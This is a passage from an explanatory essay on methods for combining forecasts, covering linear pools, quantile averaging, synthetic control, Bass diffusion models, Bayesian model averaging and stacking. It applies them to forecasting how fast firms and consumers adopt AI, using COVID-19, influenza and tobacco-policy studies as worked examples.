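Howerton and colleagues recommend the linear pool when the models represent rival hypotheses, such as permanent and waning immunity, and quantile averaging when the differences between models resemble sampling error, as in repeated polls of one population.

Whether to blend or mix can depend on the question. The same four models were rival hypotheses about the total but more like noisy estimates of the peak. A forecaster therefore has to decide separately for each quantity whether electricity and the internet are rival precedents for AI, by considering whether the differences between them matter for that quantity.

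She may also need both methods in one forecast. Howerton and colleagues note that models can fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that one method may suit combining the models within a group and the other combining the groups. In their simulation, a forecaster could average the quantiles of the two models with permanent immunity, do the same for the two with waning immunity, and then pool the two results. Someone with three estimates of how fast factories electrified and two of how fast offices adopted the internet could treat her analogues the same way.

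Pooling differences that are really sampling error exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may lead a government to act more drastically than it needs to. Averaging away a real disagreement may leave it unprepared. The modellers may not publish enough detail to show which kind of disagreement they have. Howerton and colleagues therefore suggest working out the decision under several methods, because the choice of method matters less if they all lead to the same action.

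### Real influenza and COVID-19 forecasts

Taylor and Meng also compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on a real epidemic, using forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The forecasts looked one to four weeks ahead and came from 74 successive weeks ending in January 2022. Their score approximates the CRPS and is measured in deaths, so lower is better. Across all 52 series, the linear pool averaged 52.6 and quantile averaging 55.5. The linear pool's advantage was largest in the 17 states with the most deaths, where the scores were 69.2 and 80.1. But quantile averaging did better for the national total, with 897.3 against 949.1.

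They also tested a compromise that averages the cumulative curves along sloping lines. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives the linear pool. In each group of states, the best fixed angle was about 80° to 85°, close to the linear pool. When they chose the angle separately for each series from its past record, it stayed near 0° in Florida and near 90° in Texas. The disease and many of the forecasting teams were the same in both states, so someone who asked why the models disagreed probably could not have predicted this difference.

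Taylor and Meng used past forecasts to decide how much to trim the pool. The trimmed pool had the best average result across the 52 series, 2.8% better than the untrimmed pool. But quantile averaging was more accurate than the pool at the highest quantiles, which matter most to someone preparing for a disaster.

The linear pool did better on influenza. Shandross and colleagues combined 42 models' forecasts of weekly US hospital admissions over two seasons, from 2021 to 2023. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better, and a simple baseline forecast scored 47.1.

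| | Linear pool | Median of quantiles | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted interval score | 34.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Average error of the median forecast | 52.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Outcomes within 50% intervals | 57% | 48% | 46% |
| Outcomes within 95% intervals | 96% | 81% | 78% |

The pool's 50% intervals were somewhat too wide, but its 95% intervals were about right. The other two methods' 95% intervals missed about a fifth of outcomes. Much of the pool's advantage came from the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually large peak at an unusual time. Many of the models were overconfident that season, so the pool's extra width helped. Quantile averaging did better in the milder season, and Shandross and colleagues expect the pool's wide intervals to be a drawback in other calm periods.

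The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub provides evidence over longer periods. It combined several research teams' projections of the epidemic 12 to 52 weeks ahead, made under stated assumptions about vaccines, variants and public health measures. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* that the organisers came to see the models as different hypotheses about the world, so from the fourth round they used a linear pool, trimming the highest and lowest values. This trimmed pool outperformed both the untrimmed pool and the median of the quantiles, and ranked first or second among the individual models in 29 of 42 comparisons.

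The Hub's result is better evidence about trimming than about the choice between pooling and quantile averaging. A median of quantiles is nearly the same as a median of probabilities, so the three methods differed mainly in how much they trimmed, from nothing to everything but the median. The evaluation did not include an ordinary quantile average.

None of these comparisons directly tests the advice to choose a method according to why the models disagree, because the researchers did not first sort the disagreements into rival hypotheses and sampling error and then check whether the recommended method was more accurate. Taylor and Meng report mixed results in other fields too. Two studies of electricity prices found the linear pool more accurate and another favoured quantile averaging, while a study of wave heights found little difference.

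### Futures outside the models' range

The linear pool's 84% success rate on total infections depends on the simulated disease, so it is not an estimate of how often pooling would give a better forecast of AI.

The simulation also made forecasting easier than it is in practice. In all ten futures, the true transmission rate lay within the range of the four original models, and at least two of them were right about immunity. Howerton and colleagues say this is unlikely in real outbreaks. The equivalent for AI would be that it was certain to follow one of the forecaster's analogues or a course between them.

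In the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections of the real COVID-19 epidemic, unanticipated variants overturned important assumptions in 7 of 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The organisers cancelled another round before publication when the Omicron variant appeared. Two rounds assumed a range of transmission rates for the Delta variant that included most later estimates, but still missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues, who evaluated the Hub, suggest this was because vaccine protection waned faster than expected and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer.

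Even in the weeks when the Hub's assumptions were still plausible, the trimmed pool's 95% intervals contained only 79% of outcomes for weekly cases, compared with 40% for the typical individual model. Pooling corrected much of the models' overconfidence, but the pool's intervals were still too narrow.

Neither method does well when the outcome is far outside the range. If the disease expected to cause 750 or 1,750 infections causes 3,000, the mixture's CRPS is 1,500 and the blend's is 1,750. The mixture's lead would still be 250 at 5,000 or 10,000 infections, when both forecasts would be far worse. If AI spreads much faster than any of its precedents, a forecaster would gain more by including a faster course than by choosing the better method.

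The Hub's organisers eventually did something similar. After Omicron, their scenarios included hypothetical variants that could evade existing immunity. In the last round evaluated, they replaced individual variants with broad categories based on how well a variant evaded immunity. According to the evaluation, these later scenarios stayed plausible throughout. The first of the four rounds still performed poorly, partly because the models differed on how immunity would wane, but the other three did well on the standard scores. A forecaster of AI could likewise add a course defined only by its speed, such as adoption twice as fast as the internet's, without finding a technology that had followed it.

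## How fast AI will be adopted

In the examples so far, the forecaster chose her weights by judgement. Once a technology has been in use for a few years, she can instead look for the weights that make her blend of analogues match the technology's early record. Economists do something similar with synthetic control, a method that represents one case by a weighted average of comparison cases. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so a synthetic control is a blend whose weights come from data.

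### Synthetic control

Economists developed the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened in one place without a particular policy. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) applied it to Proposition 99, a tobacco control law that California passed in 1988. The law raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales fell afterwards, but they had already been falling, so the researchers had to estimate how far sales would have fallen without the law.

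They started with a donor pool, the set of comparison cases used to build the average. They left out the District of Columbia and any state that had introduced a large tobacco programme of its own or raised its cigarette tax by 50 cents or more, which left 38 states.

They then fitted the weights. Let X_h1 be California's value for characteristic h, and X_hj the value for donor state j. The weights w_j are the ones that minimise

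Σ_h v_h (X_h1 − Σ_j w_j X_hj)²

where v_h is the importance of matching characteristic h. The characteristics were the price of cigarettes, income, beer consumption, the share of people aged 15 to 24, and cigarette sales per person in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The researchers set the v_h so that the weighted average tracked California's sales as closely as possible from 1970 to 1988.

| State | Weight in synthetic California |
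|---|---|
| Utah | 0.334 |
| Nevada | 0.234 |
| Montana | 0.199 |
| Colorado | 0.164 |
| Connecticut | 0.069 |

The other 33 states had a weight of zero. In 1988, Californians bought 90.1 packs each, compared with 91.6 for synthetic California and an average of 114.2 for all 38 states.

Finally, the researchers extended the weighted path by applying the same weights to the five states' sales after 1988. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in synthetic California. To check whether chance could explain this gap, they repeated the procedure for each of the 38 donor states, as if that state had passed the law. No donor state diverged from its synthetic version as much as California did, relative to how closely the two had matched beforehand.

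Utah's weight of 0.334 is its share of an average that resembled California, not a one-in-three chance that California would have followed Utah. The method also produces a single figure for each year, with no range around it.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a test that comes closer to forecasting. To estimate how reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany, researchers had built a synthetic West Germany, a weighted blend of other countries, mostly Austria, the United States and Japan. They then pretended that reunification had happened in 1980 and refitted the weights using only data from before 1980. The new blend still tracked West German income closely through the 1980s.

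Even this was easier than a real forecast, because the researchers used the donors' actual incomes in the 1980s, which a forecaster in 1980 would not have had. Austria and West Germany also went through the same oil shocks and recessions, and Abadie explains that synthetic control is designed to use such shared movements.

A forecaster of AI knows how donor technologies such as electricity and the internet spread after their early years. But she has to align the technologies by years since introduction, so year 10 falls in a different decade for each. A recession that slowed electricity's adoption in its twentieth year would not affect AI in its own twentieth year. She can use the general shape of the donors' adoption curves, but she can't rely on the shared events that made synthetic West Germany accurate.

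### Two adoption curves at equal weights

Adoption often follows an S-shaped course, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. Forecasters commonly describe it with a logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where s is the share of firms using the technology, m is the midpoint, the year in which half of firms use it, and k is the slope, which is higher when adoption is faster.

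Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two analogues with invented curves. The fast one has its midpoint in year 6 and a slope of 0.5, and the slow one has its midpoint in year 30 and a slope of 0.2.

| Year | Fast curve | Slow curve | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 45% |
| 15 | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 20 | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

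The blend reaches 50% in year 12.9, when 0.5(t − 6) = 0.2(30 − t). At that point, the share of firms that have yet to adopt on the fast curve equals the share that have already adopted on the slow one. Adoption then almost stops, gaining about six percentage points by year 20. The blend grows by 6 points a year around year 6, 0.7 points around year 16, and 2.5 points around year 30. Neither precedent contains such a stall, because a logistic curve speeds up once and then slows down once.

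Under the mixture, half of firms use AI by either year 6 or year 30, and the forecaster considers the two equally likely. The chance that half of firms use AI by year 10 is therefore 50%. Under the blend, that chance is zero, because only 45% of firms use AI by then.

A realistic forecast allows for some error around each curve, which narrows the gap. If the error in year 10 is normal with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the blend gives a 16% chance that at least half of firms use AI. The mixture still gives a 50% chance, because both curves are far from the threshold.

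The blend is also the mixture's mean, so a forecaster who believes in the mixture but plots its mean will draw the same stall around year 15, even though she thinks AI adoption will not stall. Readers could easily mistake the stall for a prediction that adoption will run into difficulty. Her weights would also soon become unequal as adoption data came in, because by year 5 one curve is at 38% and the other at 1%.

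The stall comes from averaging the shares of firms, and it disappears if the forecaster averages dates instead. On a logistic curve with midpoint m and slope k, adoption reaches a share s of firms in year m + ln(s/(1 − s))/k. Averaging these dates for the two curves gives 18 + 3.5 ln(s/(1 − s)), which is another logistic curve, with its midpoint in year 18 and a slope of 0.29. She could also average the midpoints and slopes directly, which gives the same midpoint but a slope of 0.35.

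| What the forecaster averages | Share in year 10 | Year of 50% adoption | Share in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of firms | 45% | 12.9 | 56% |
| Dates | 9% | 18 | 64% |
| Midpoints and slopes | 6% | 18 | 67% |

All three blends weight the same two precedents equally, yet they range from 6% to 45% of firms in year 10. Anyone who reports a blended adoption forecast should therefore state what they averaged as well as the weights they used.

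### Fitting weights to a short record

Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of cigarette sales from before the law. They explain the value of a long record with a model in which the outcome for case j in year t is

Y_jt = δ_t + θ_t Z_j + λ_t μ_j + ε_jt

Here δ_t is a trend common to all cases, Z_j stands for observable characteristics, μ_j for unobservable ones, and ε_jt for temporary shocks. The effects of the characteristics, θ_t and λ_t, can change from year to year. A weighted average that matches both Z and μ will give the right forecast on average. Researchers can't directly check the match on μ, but an average that tracks the outcome closely for many years probably matches it.

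When the record is short, temporary shocks can produce a close match by luck. In this model, the upper limit on the resulting bias shrinks as the record gets longer and grows with the number of donors. A forecaster with three years of data on AI may therefore do worse by searching through thirty past technologies than by choosing three sensible ones.

The two adoption curves show how little a good early match can prove. Suppose AI's true course is a single logistic curve with its midpoint in year 7.9 and a slope of 0.465. For the first three years, it stays within a tenth of a percentage point of the equal-weight blend:

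| Year | Blend | AI's true course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 52% | 96% |

No survey of firms is precise enough to tell the two apart by year 3. A forecaster who fitted her weights to these data would choose equal weights, see an almost perfect match, and then be wrong by more than 40 points in year 15.

Measurement error also has a larger effect the further ahead the forecaster projects. In year 3 the fast curve is at 18.2% and the slow one at 0.4%, so an error of 2 points in AI's measured share changes the fast curve's weight by 0.11. By year 20 the curves are 88 points apart, so that change in weight shifts the forecast by 10 points. If she had fitted the weight to year 1 alone, the same measurement error would shift the year 20 forecast by 24 points.

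A forecaster of AI can adapt some of the checks that Abadie recommends. She can split the early record in two, fit the weights to the first part and see how well they predict the second, although three or four annual figures are very few to split. She can drop one analogue at a time and see how much the forecast changes. She can also publish her weights before later figures arrive, so that she can't choose weights that make her look right.

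The test that Abadie and colleagues ran on the donor states may be the most useful here. The forecaster can treat each past technology as if it were new, fit weights on the others to its first three years, and compare the resulting forecast with what happened next. The errors would give her a rough idea of how wide a range to put around her forecast for AI. That range would probably still be too narrow, since she knows about these technologies only because they succeeded.

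### Cases outside the donors' range

New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the donor pool in every year before 1988. A weighted average of the other states can't exceed the highest of them, so no combination could match New Hampshire. Its synthetic version typically missed the actual figure by almost 60 packs per person, compared with less than 2 for California. Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic control when the fit is this poor.

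If AI spread faster than every technology in the donor pool, it would be in New Hampshire's position, and no weighted average of the pool's curves could match it. A forecaster could then allow weights below 0 or above 1, but she would be extrapolating. Suppose 22% of firms use AI in year 3, when the fast curve is at only 18%. A weight of 1.2 on the fast curve and −0.2 on the slow one roughly fits that figure, but the same weights imply that an impossible 105% of firms will use AI in year 10.

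Abadie suggests matching changes or growth rates when donors cannot match the level. He warns that this can make the data noisier and that sometimes the level matters too. The level matters for adoption because a technology that 60% of firms already use has less room to grow than the internet had when 5% of firms used it. The internet's growth rate at that stage is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a technology will spread.

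### The error from averaging unlike cases

A case can lie well within the range of the donor cases and still not follow any average of them. Abadie and colleagues give the example of averaging two states equally, one 65% white and the other 95% white. The average will resemble a state that is 80% white if the outcome changes in proportion to racial composition, but may not if the relationship is curved. They call the resulting error interpolation bias.

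Averaging analogues works especially badly for adoption curves. Suppose the midpoint and slope of a technology's curve change in proportion to the amount of reorganisation it requires, and AI requires an amount exactly halfway between the two analogues. AI's midpoint will then be in year 18 and its slope will be 0.35. Only 6% of firms will use it in year 10, although the average of the two analogues' shares that year is 45%. The forecaster was right that AI lay halfway between the analogues, and her weights were right, but she averaged their shares instead of their midpoints and slopes.

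Researchers can reduce this error by restricting the donor pool to similar cases. Those studying West Germany used only OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Someone forecasting AI adoption might likewise keep office software and the internet but drop tractors and electric motors. But a narrower pool covers a narrower range, so AI is more likely to fall outside it.

Abadie also describes a version of the method that adds a penalty for using dissimilar donors. Besides the gap between the case and the weighted average, it minimises

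λ Σ_j w_j ‖X_1 − X_j‖²

where ‖X_1 − X_j‖ is the distance between the case and donor j, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As λ grows, the weights concentrate on the donors closest to the case, until only the nearest one remains. That avoids averaging unlike technologies, but it commits the forecaster to one analogue. If she isn't sure which one is nearest, she needs a mixture to express her doubt.

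### Averaging whole distributions

Two economies can have the same average use of AI even if every firm in one uses it for a few tasks, while a tenth of firms in the other use it for nearly everything. Synthetic control cannot distinguish them because it works with one figure for each case and year.

Gunsilius (2020), in *Distributional synthetic controls*, extends the method to whole distributions, such as the incomes of all families in a state. He averages the donors' quantile functions, so the result is the Vincent average described earlier, with weights fitted to data. If Q_1(p) is the quantile function of the case of interest and Q_j(p) that of donor j, the weights minimise the total squared gap between them:

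∫ (Q_1(p) − Σ_j w_j Q_j(p))² dp

Each donor state has one weight for the whole distribution, so it cannot count heavily among poor families and barely among rich ones.

Gunsilius explains his choice to average quantile functions with an example of four normal distributions that have the same small spread and means of −4, −2, 2 and 4. The target is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 0. The average of the four quantile functions matches the target exactly, while a linear mixture has four separate peaks and almost no probability near 0. He calls the quantile average "geometrically faithful" because it reproduces features of the target such as its range and quantiles.

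The example depends on the target having one peak. If the target were a state with four distinct groups of people, only the mixture would match it. These distributions also describe differences among people or firms, not a forecaster's uncertainty. Even a perfect match to the spread of AI use across firms would not show how far all firms together might be ahead of or behind the forecast.

Software for the method offers the other rule as an option. R Documentation's *Distributional Synthetic Controls*, the manual for a package in the statistical language R, describes a "mixture" setting that fits the donors' cumulative distributions instead of their quantile functions. The manual recommends this setting for categorical variables, which place each person or firm in one of a few groups.

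Whether a firm uses AI is a yes-or-no variable, with users coded as 1 and non-users as 0. If one donor has 20% users and another has 70%, averaging their quantile functions at equal weights gives a population in which 30% of firms score 0, 50% score 0.5 and 20% score 1, but no firm can score 0.5. Averaging their cumulative distributions instead gives 45% users and 55% non-users, which is possible.

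Despite its name, the setting produces a blend in the sense used here, because it combines the donors into one population with 45% users. Under the forecaster's mixture, the population would have either 20% or 70% users.

By default, the package's weights sum to one but can be negative, so its forecasts can extrapolate beyond the donors unless the user forbids negative weights.

Gunsilius writes that the method can work with as little as one period of data from before the policy. This requires the cases to keep the same relative distances from one another over time, which adoption curves generally don't do. In the example of AI's true course, AI was halfway between the slow and fast curves in year 1 but almost level with the fast one by year 15.

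mlsynth's *Distributional Synthetic Control (DSC)*, the documentation for a version in the programming language Python, advises against the method when the record is short and the donors are changing quickly. It also advises against it when the case lies outside the donors' range. Forecasters of AI may face both problems at once. The documentation adds that with only one figure for each case and date, the method reduces to ordinary synthetic control. Most historical adoption records are of that kind, so for now the extension is more useful for studying AI's spread across firms than for forecasting it from electricity's.

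### Consumers and firms

A blend is literally right when total adoption is the sum of groups that follow different courses, and consumers and firms may be two such groups. Consumers might take up AI as quickly as they took up a popular phone app, while firms take decades, as they did with electric power. The stall in the blended curve would then be a real prediction that adoption will pause once nearly all consumers use AI but few firms do.

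In American surveys from 2025, a much larger share of adults than of firms reported using AI. In a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. In the Census Bureau's business survey that month, just under 10% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% in autumn 2023.

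Firms trail adults in AI use, but the figures suggest that they started later and were adopting it at least as fast. On a logistic curve, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share using AI, rises by a constant k each year, so two figures are enough to estimate k. The estimate is about 0.4 for adults and slightly more than 0.5 for firms. If both groups kept to these curves, half of firms would use AI around 2030, roughly five years after half of adults did. The curves are close enough that an equal-weight total would grow without stalling.

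This is weak evidence, because each slope is calculated from two survey figures on the assumption that everyone will eventually use AI. But it counts against the simple view that consumers are adopting AI the way they adopted the internet and firms the way they adopted electricity. The slow curve in the worked example, with a slope of 0.2, would not fit the growth in firms' use of AI.

The two surveys also measure different things. An adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, but a firm whose staff draft letters with one may answer that it doesn't use AI to produce anything. More than a third of workers in the adult survey said they used generative AI at work, so many people counted as users in that survey even though their employers counted as non-users in the other. The forecaster cannot add a share of adults to a share of firms, so she would need a common unit, such as hours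 of use or money spent, to calculate each group's weight.

Even when a forecaster knows the groups and their sizes, she may not know which curve each will follow. Suppose consumers and firms count equally towards total adoption, and each group has an even chance of following the fast or the slow curve. Total adoption reaches half by year 10 only if both groups are fast, because one fast group and one slow group give 45%. If the groups' curves are independent, the chance that both are fast is 25%. If the groups always follow the same curve, perhaps because both depend on how good the models become, the chance is 50%, as in the original mixture. The forecaster therefore has to judge how closely the groups are linked as well as how likely each is to be fast.

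### Choosing analogues in the Bass model

Companies that launch new products have long had to forecast adoption with no sales record at all. Many use a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures how readily people buy without the influence of earlier buyers, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. Multiplying F by the size of the eventual market gives total sales. When q is greater than p, new purchases peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years.

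Before a product launches, a forecaster can borrow p and q from an earlier product, which marketing researchers call guessing by analogy. She can use the product that seems closest, or average the coefficients of several products, weighted by their similarity to the new one. Forecasters also commonly start from the average across many past products. In one review of published studies, the averages were about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which implies that new adoptions peak about six years after launch.

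Averaging coefficients is a blend, but unlike averaging market shares, it always gives a single wave of adoption. Suppose two earlier products both had a p of 0.01, but the first had a q of 0.6 and the second a q of 0.2. Purchases peaked after 6.7 years for the first and 14.3 years for the second. The average q is 0.4, which puts the new product's peak at 9 years. A company that built its factory for year 9 would be late if the product followed the first analogue and would have idle machines for several years if it followed the second. A mixture would show that risk, and the company might then build in stages.

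A well-known success of guessing by analogy is the forecast that Bass and his colleagues prepared for the satellite broadcaster DirecTV in 1992, two years before its US launch. They estimated the eventual market from a survey of people's intentions, and the speed of adoption from earlier television products. They forecast that about 9.4 million homes would have satellite television by mid-1999. The actual number was about 10 million, so the forecast was around 6% too low.

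The result is encouraging, but the forecasters published their account after the outcome was known, and companies have little reason to publicise forecasts that failed. The forecasters also had an easier task than someone forecasting AI, because satellite television did much the same job as cable and households could say whether they would pay for it. A manager asked today how much of her firm's work AI will do in ten years has to guess what AI will be able to do by then, so her answer is a poor substitute for the survey DirecTV used to estimate the size of its market. The Bass model cannot supply that estimate either, because p and q describe only how quickly a technology fills its market.

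## How new evidence changes the weights

A company that forecasts sales of a new product from earlier products can revise the weight it gives each analogue after sales begin. Someone forecasting AI can do the same as surveys of firms come in. The same data can push the weights in a mixture close to 0 or 1 but barely change the weights in a blend.

### Bayes' rule and least squares

To revise a mixture, the forecaster multiplies each analogue's weight w_i by its likelihood L_i, which is the probability (or probability density) that the analogue gave to the figures she has now seen. She then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

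new w_i = w_i L_i / Σ_j w_j L_j

Bayesian model averaging, or BMA, is a linear pool with these revised probabilities as its weights. It assumes that exactly one model on the list generated all the data. Suppose the figure for year t, y_t, is the analogue's value f_i(t) plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The likelihood is then proportional to

exp(−Σ_t (y_t − f_i(t))² / 2σ²)

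To revise a blend of two analogues, she refits it by least squares, choosing the share w of the first that minimises

Σ_t (y_t − w f_1(t) − (1 − w) f_2(t))²

The solution is w = Σ_t d_t (y_t − f_2(t)) / Σ_t d_t², where d_t = f_1(t) − f_2(t). If this value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, w is whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer.

In the earlier example, the fast adoption curve reaches half of firms in year 6 and the slow one does so in year 30. The forecaster gives the two curves equal weights and assumes errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Surveys then find that 15% of firms use AI in year 4 and 40% in year 8.

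| Year | Fast curve | Slow curve | Survey | Probability of fast curve | Fast curve's share of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.9% | 0.5% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 73.1% | 1.2% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.54 |

In year 4, the fast curve is off by 11.9 points and the slow curve by 14.5. The observed figure is therefore 1.4 times as likely under the fast curve as under the slow one (0.49 to 0.35), which raises the fast curve's probability from 0.50 to 0.58. In year 8, the errors are 33.1 and 38.8 points, and the observed figure is 7.7 times as likely under the fast curve. Together, the two figures raise the fast curve's probability to 0.92.

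The blend fitted to both figures implies 14.8% in year 4 and 40.1% in year 8, almost exactly what the surveys found. But the mixture now puts most of its weight on a curve that predicted 73% for year 8, when the surveyed figure was about 40%.

### Why the mixture becomes so confident

Bayes' rule compares the analogues only with each other, so an analogue can gain weight while predicting badly, as long as the other one predicts worse. With two curves and normal errors, each new figure adds

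d (y − m) / σ²

to the logarithm of the odds on the fast curve, where d is the gap between the curves that year and m is the point halfway between them. In year 8 the gap is 71.9 points and the halfway point is 37.2%. The survey figure was only 2.8 points above halfway, well within its margin of error, but the large gap turned this small difference into strong evidence.

If the year 8 figure had been 35% instead of 40%, the fast curve's probability would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.23, but its share of the blend would have fallen only from 0.54 to 0.48.

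Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same behaviour in a simpler problem while investigating why biologists' estimates of evolutionary trees so often come with probabilities close to 100%. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and BMA is used to weigh two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. The models are equally wrong, yet in about 73% of such experiments chance variation in the tosses gives one of them a probability above 0.99.

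Yang and Zhu then made one model slightly better by changing its 40% to 42%. With enough tosses, the better model always ends up with nearly all the probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments. They conclude that the method can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable".

Evidence can make a forecaster almost certain of either of two wrong models only when the models are wrong in opposite directions. If two models give a fair coin a 40% and a 42% chance of heads, the weight reliably moves to the 42% model, because the true chance of 50% is above both. Similarly, if a forecaster's analogues are all slower than AI, the weight will move steadily to the fastest one. If AI's pace falls between theirs, she may become almost certain of an analogue that is too slow or of one that is too fast.

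### Minka's three circles

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes BMA as "soft model selection". He was responding to a study by Pedro Domingos, who had compared several ways of combining models and was surprised that BMA did worst. Minka argued that people had misunderstood what BMA was for. Its weights represent uncertainty about which single model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as data arrive.

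His example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it is inside at least two circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each of the three models uses one circle and predicts "o" for every point inside it. Each model therefore misclassifies points that are only in its own circle and points that are in both of the other circles but not its own. If the three models vote with equal weights, the majority is always right.

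Bayesian model averaging (BMA) starts with equal weights, but the circles are not placed quite symmetrically, so one makes slightly fewer mistakes than the others, and BMA gradually moves all the weight to it. BMA's predictions get worse as it sees more data. Minka notes that BMA would eventually put all the weight on the better of two models even if their error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

With such similar models, it could take a great many observations. The adoption example needed only two, because the curves were so far apart.

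### Checks on the list of analogues

The forecaster can discover that neither curve is right by checking how well each fits the data on its own. The fast curve missed the year 8 figure by 3.3 standard deviations. If the fast curve were true, the two figures together would fit it this badly about once in 500 times. The slow curve would fit as badly as it does about once in 5,000 times if it were true. A weight of 0.92 on the fast curve means only that it fits better than the slow curve, though both fit poorly.

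She can also compare each new figure with the forecast she made beforehand. After year 4, her mixture gave a 0.7% chance that the year 8 figure would be between 30% and 50%. The mixture's mean for year 8 was 43%, so if she had published only the mean, her forecast would have looked accurate.

Another safeguard is to include "none of these" on the list from the start. Suppose she gives 0.45 to each curve and 0.1 to a vague alternative in which any share of firms from 0 to 100% is equally likely in each survey. The alternative's probability falls to 0.06 after year 4, because both curves fit that figure fairly well, and then jumps to 0.86 after year 8. The alternative offers no useful forecast of year 15, but its high probability is a sign that she needs another analogue.

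The results depend on the assumed size of the errors. With a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the fast curve's probability after year 8 would be 0.64, and its miss would no longer be alarming. The errors may also be related. If a survey overcounts AI users every year for the same reason, a forecaster who treats its figures as independent will be too confident.

The blend should fit every date with a single weight, and it passes this check. Fitting each year separately gives the fast curve a share of 0.55 in year 4 and 0.54 in year 8.

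### Tests in which the true process is missing

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true process is one of the candidate models, and M-open if it isn't and nobody can write it down. BMA is designed for M-closed problems. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the usual software for BMA also assumes by default that the true model is among the candidates.

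The main alternative is stacking, which sets weights to maximize predictive accuracy. The statistician leaves out part of the data, fits each model to the rest, and records its predictions for the part left out. After repeating this for every part, she picks the weights that would have given the best combined predictions.

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, tested both methods on simulated data in which an outcome depended on several predictors. Three candidate models each used three predictors, with none in common. Clarke varied the process that generated the data, drew samples of 100 observations, and measured the squared error in the predictors' estimated effects.

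| True process | BMA's error | Stacking's error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the candidates | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| Some predictors from each of the three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Predictors from two candidates and one from outside the list | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Predictors from one candidate and two from outside the list | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA did better when one candidate was true, and stacking did better when the truth combined parts of several. BMA also did slightly better in the last case. Clarke attributes this to the two missing predictors acting like extra noise around the nearest candidate, which left little to gain from combining it with the others.

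In another of Clarke's tests, the truth was at first the sum of three predictors. That sum was on the list of candidate models, and BMA's error was 0.043. Clarke then raised one predictor to the power 0.8 and another to 1.2. BMA's error rose to 6.25, while the best version of stacking had an error of 4.53. Before the change, that version's error had been 0.412, almost ten times BMA's.

These are errors in a model's estimated effects, which may matter less to a forecaster than wrong predictions. In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) tested predictions directly on 50 public data sets, where the task was to assign each case to a class, such as a species of iris. For each data set they trained ten decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features, and combined the trees in several ways.

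| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| BMA | 81.64% |
| Equal votes (bagging) | 82.79% |
| Boosting, which trains later trees on earlier mistakes | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |

Bayesian model averaging did worse than a single decision tree trained on all the data. Monteith and colleagues show that its weights quickly become unequal. On 100 cases, a tree that gets 95 right receives 17 times the weight of one that gets 94 right.

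BMA loses to equal voting less consistently than the averages suggest, because two data sets account for about 70% of the gap. On one of them, a yeast data set, BMA was right 31% of the time and equal voting 60%. On many of the others, the two were almost equally accurate. Bayesian model combination, which applies Bayes' rule to weighted votes instead of single trees, beat both BMA and boosting, but only its lead over BMA was statistically significant.

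### Stacking means and stacking distributions

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extended stacking from single predictions to whole distributions. In its simplest example, the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, and the eight candidates are normal distributions with means of 1 through 8. All have a standard deviation of 1. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) puts all its weight on the candidate with a mean of 3. Stacking keeps weight on more than one candidate, and its forecasts scored better than BMA's in all but the smallest samples.

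The researchers then added copies of the candidate with a mean of 4. BMA gave that candidate more weight each time and its forecasts got worse, while stacking was practically unaffected. A forecaster who lists the internet, email and cloud computing as separate analogues may be giving one precedent too much weight in the same way. If the three are nearly copies of one precedent, she should divide that precedent's initial weight among them.

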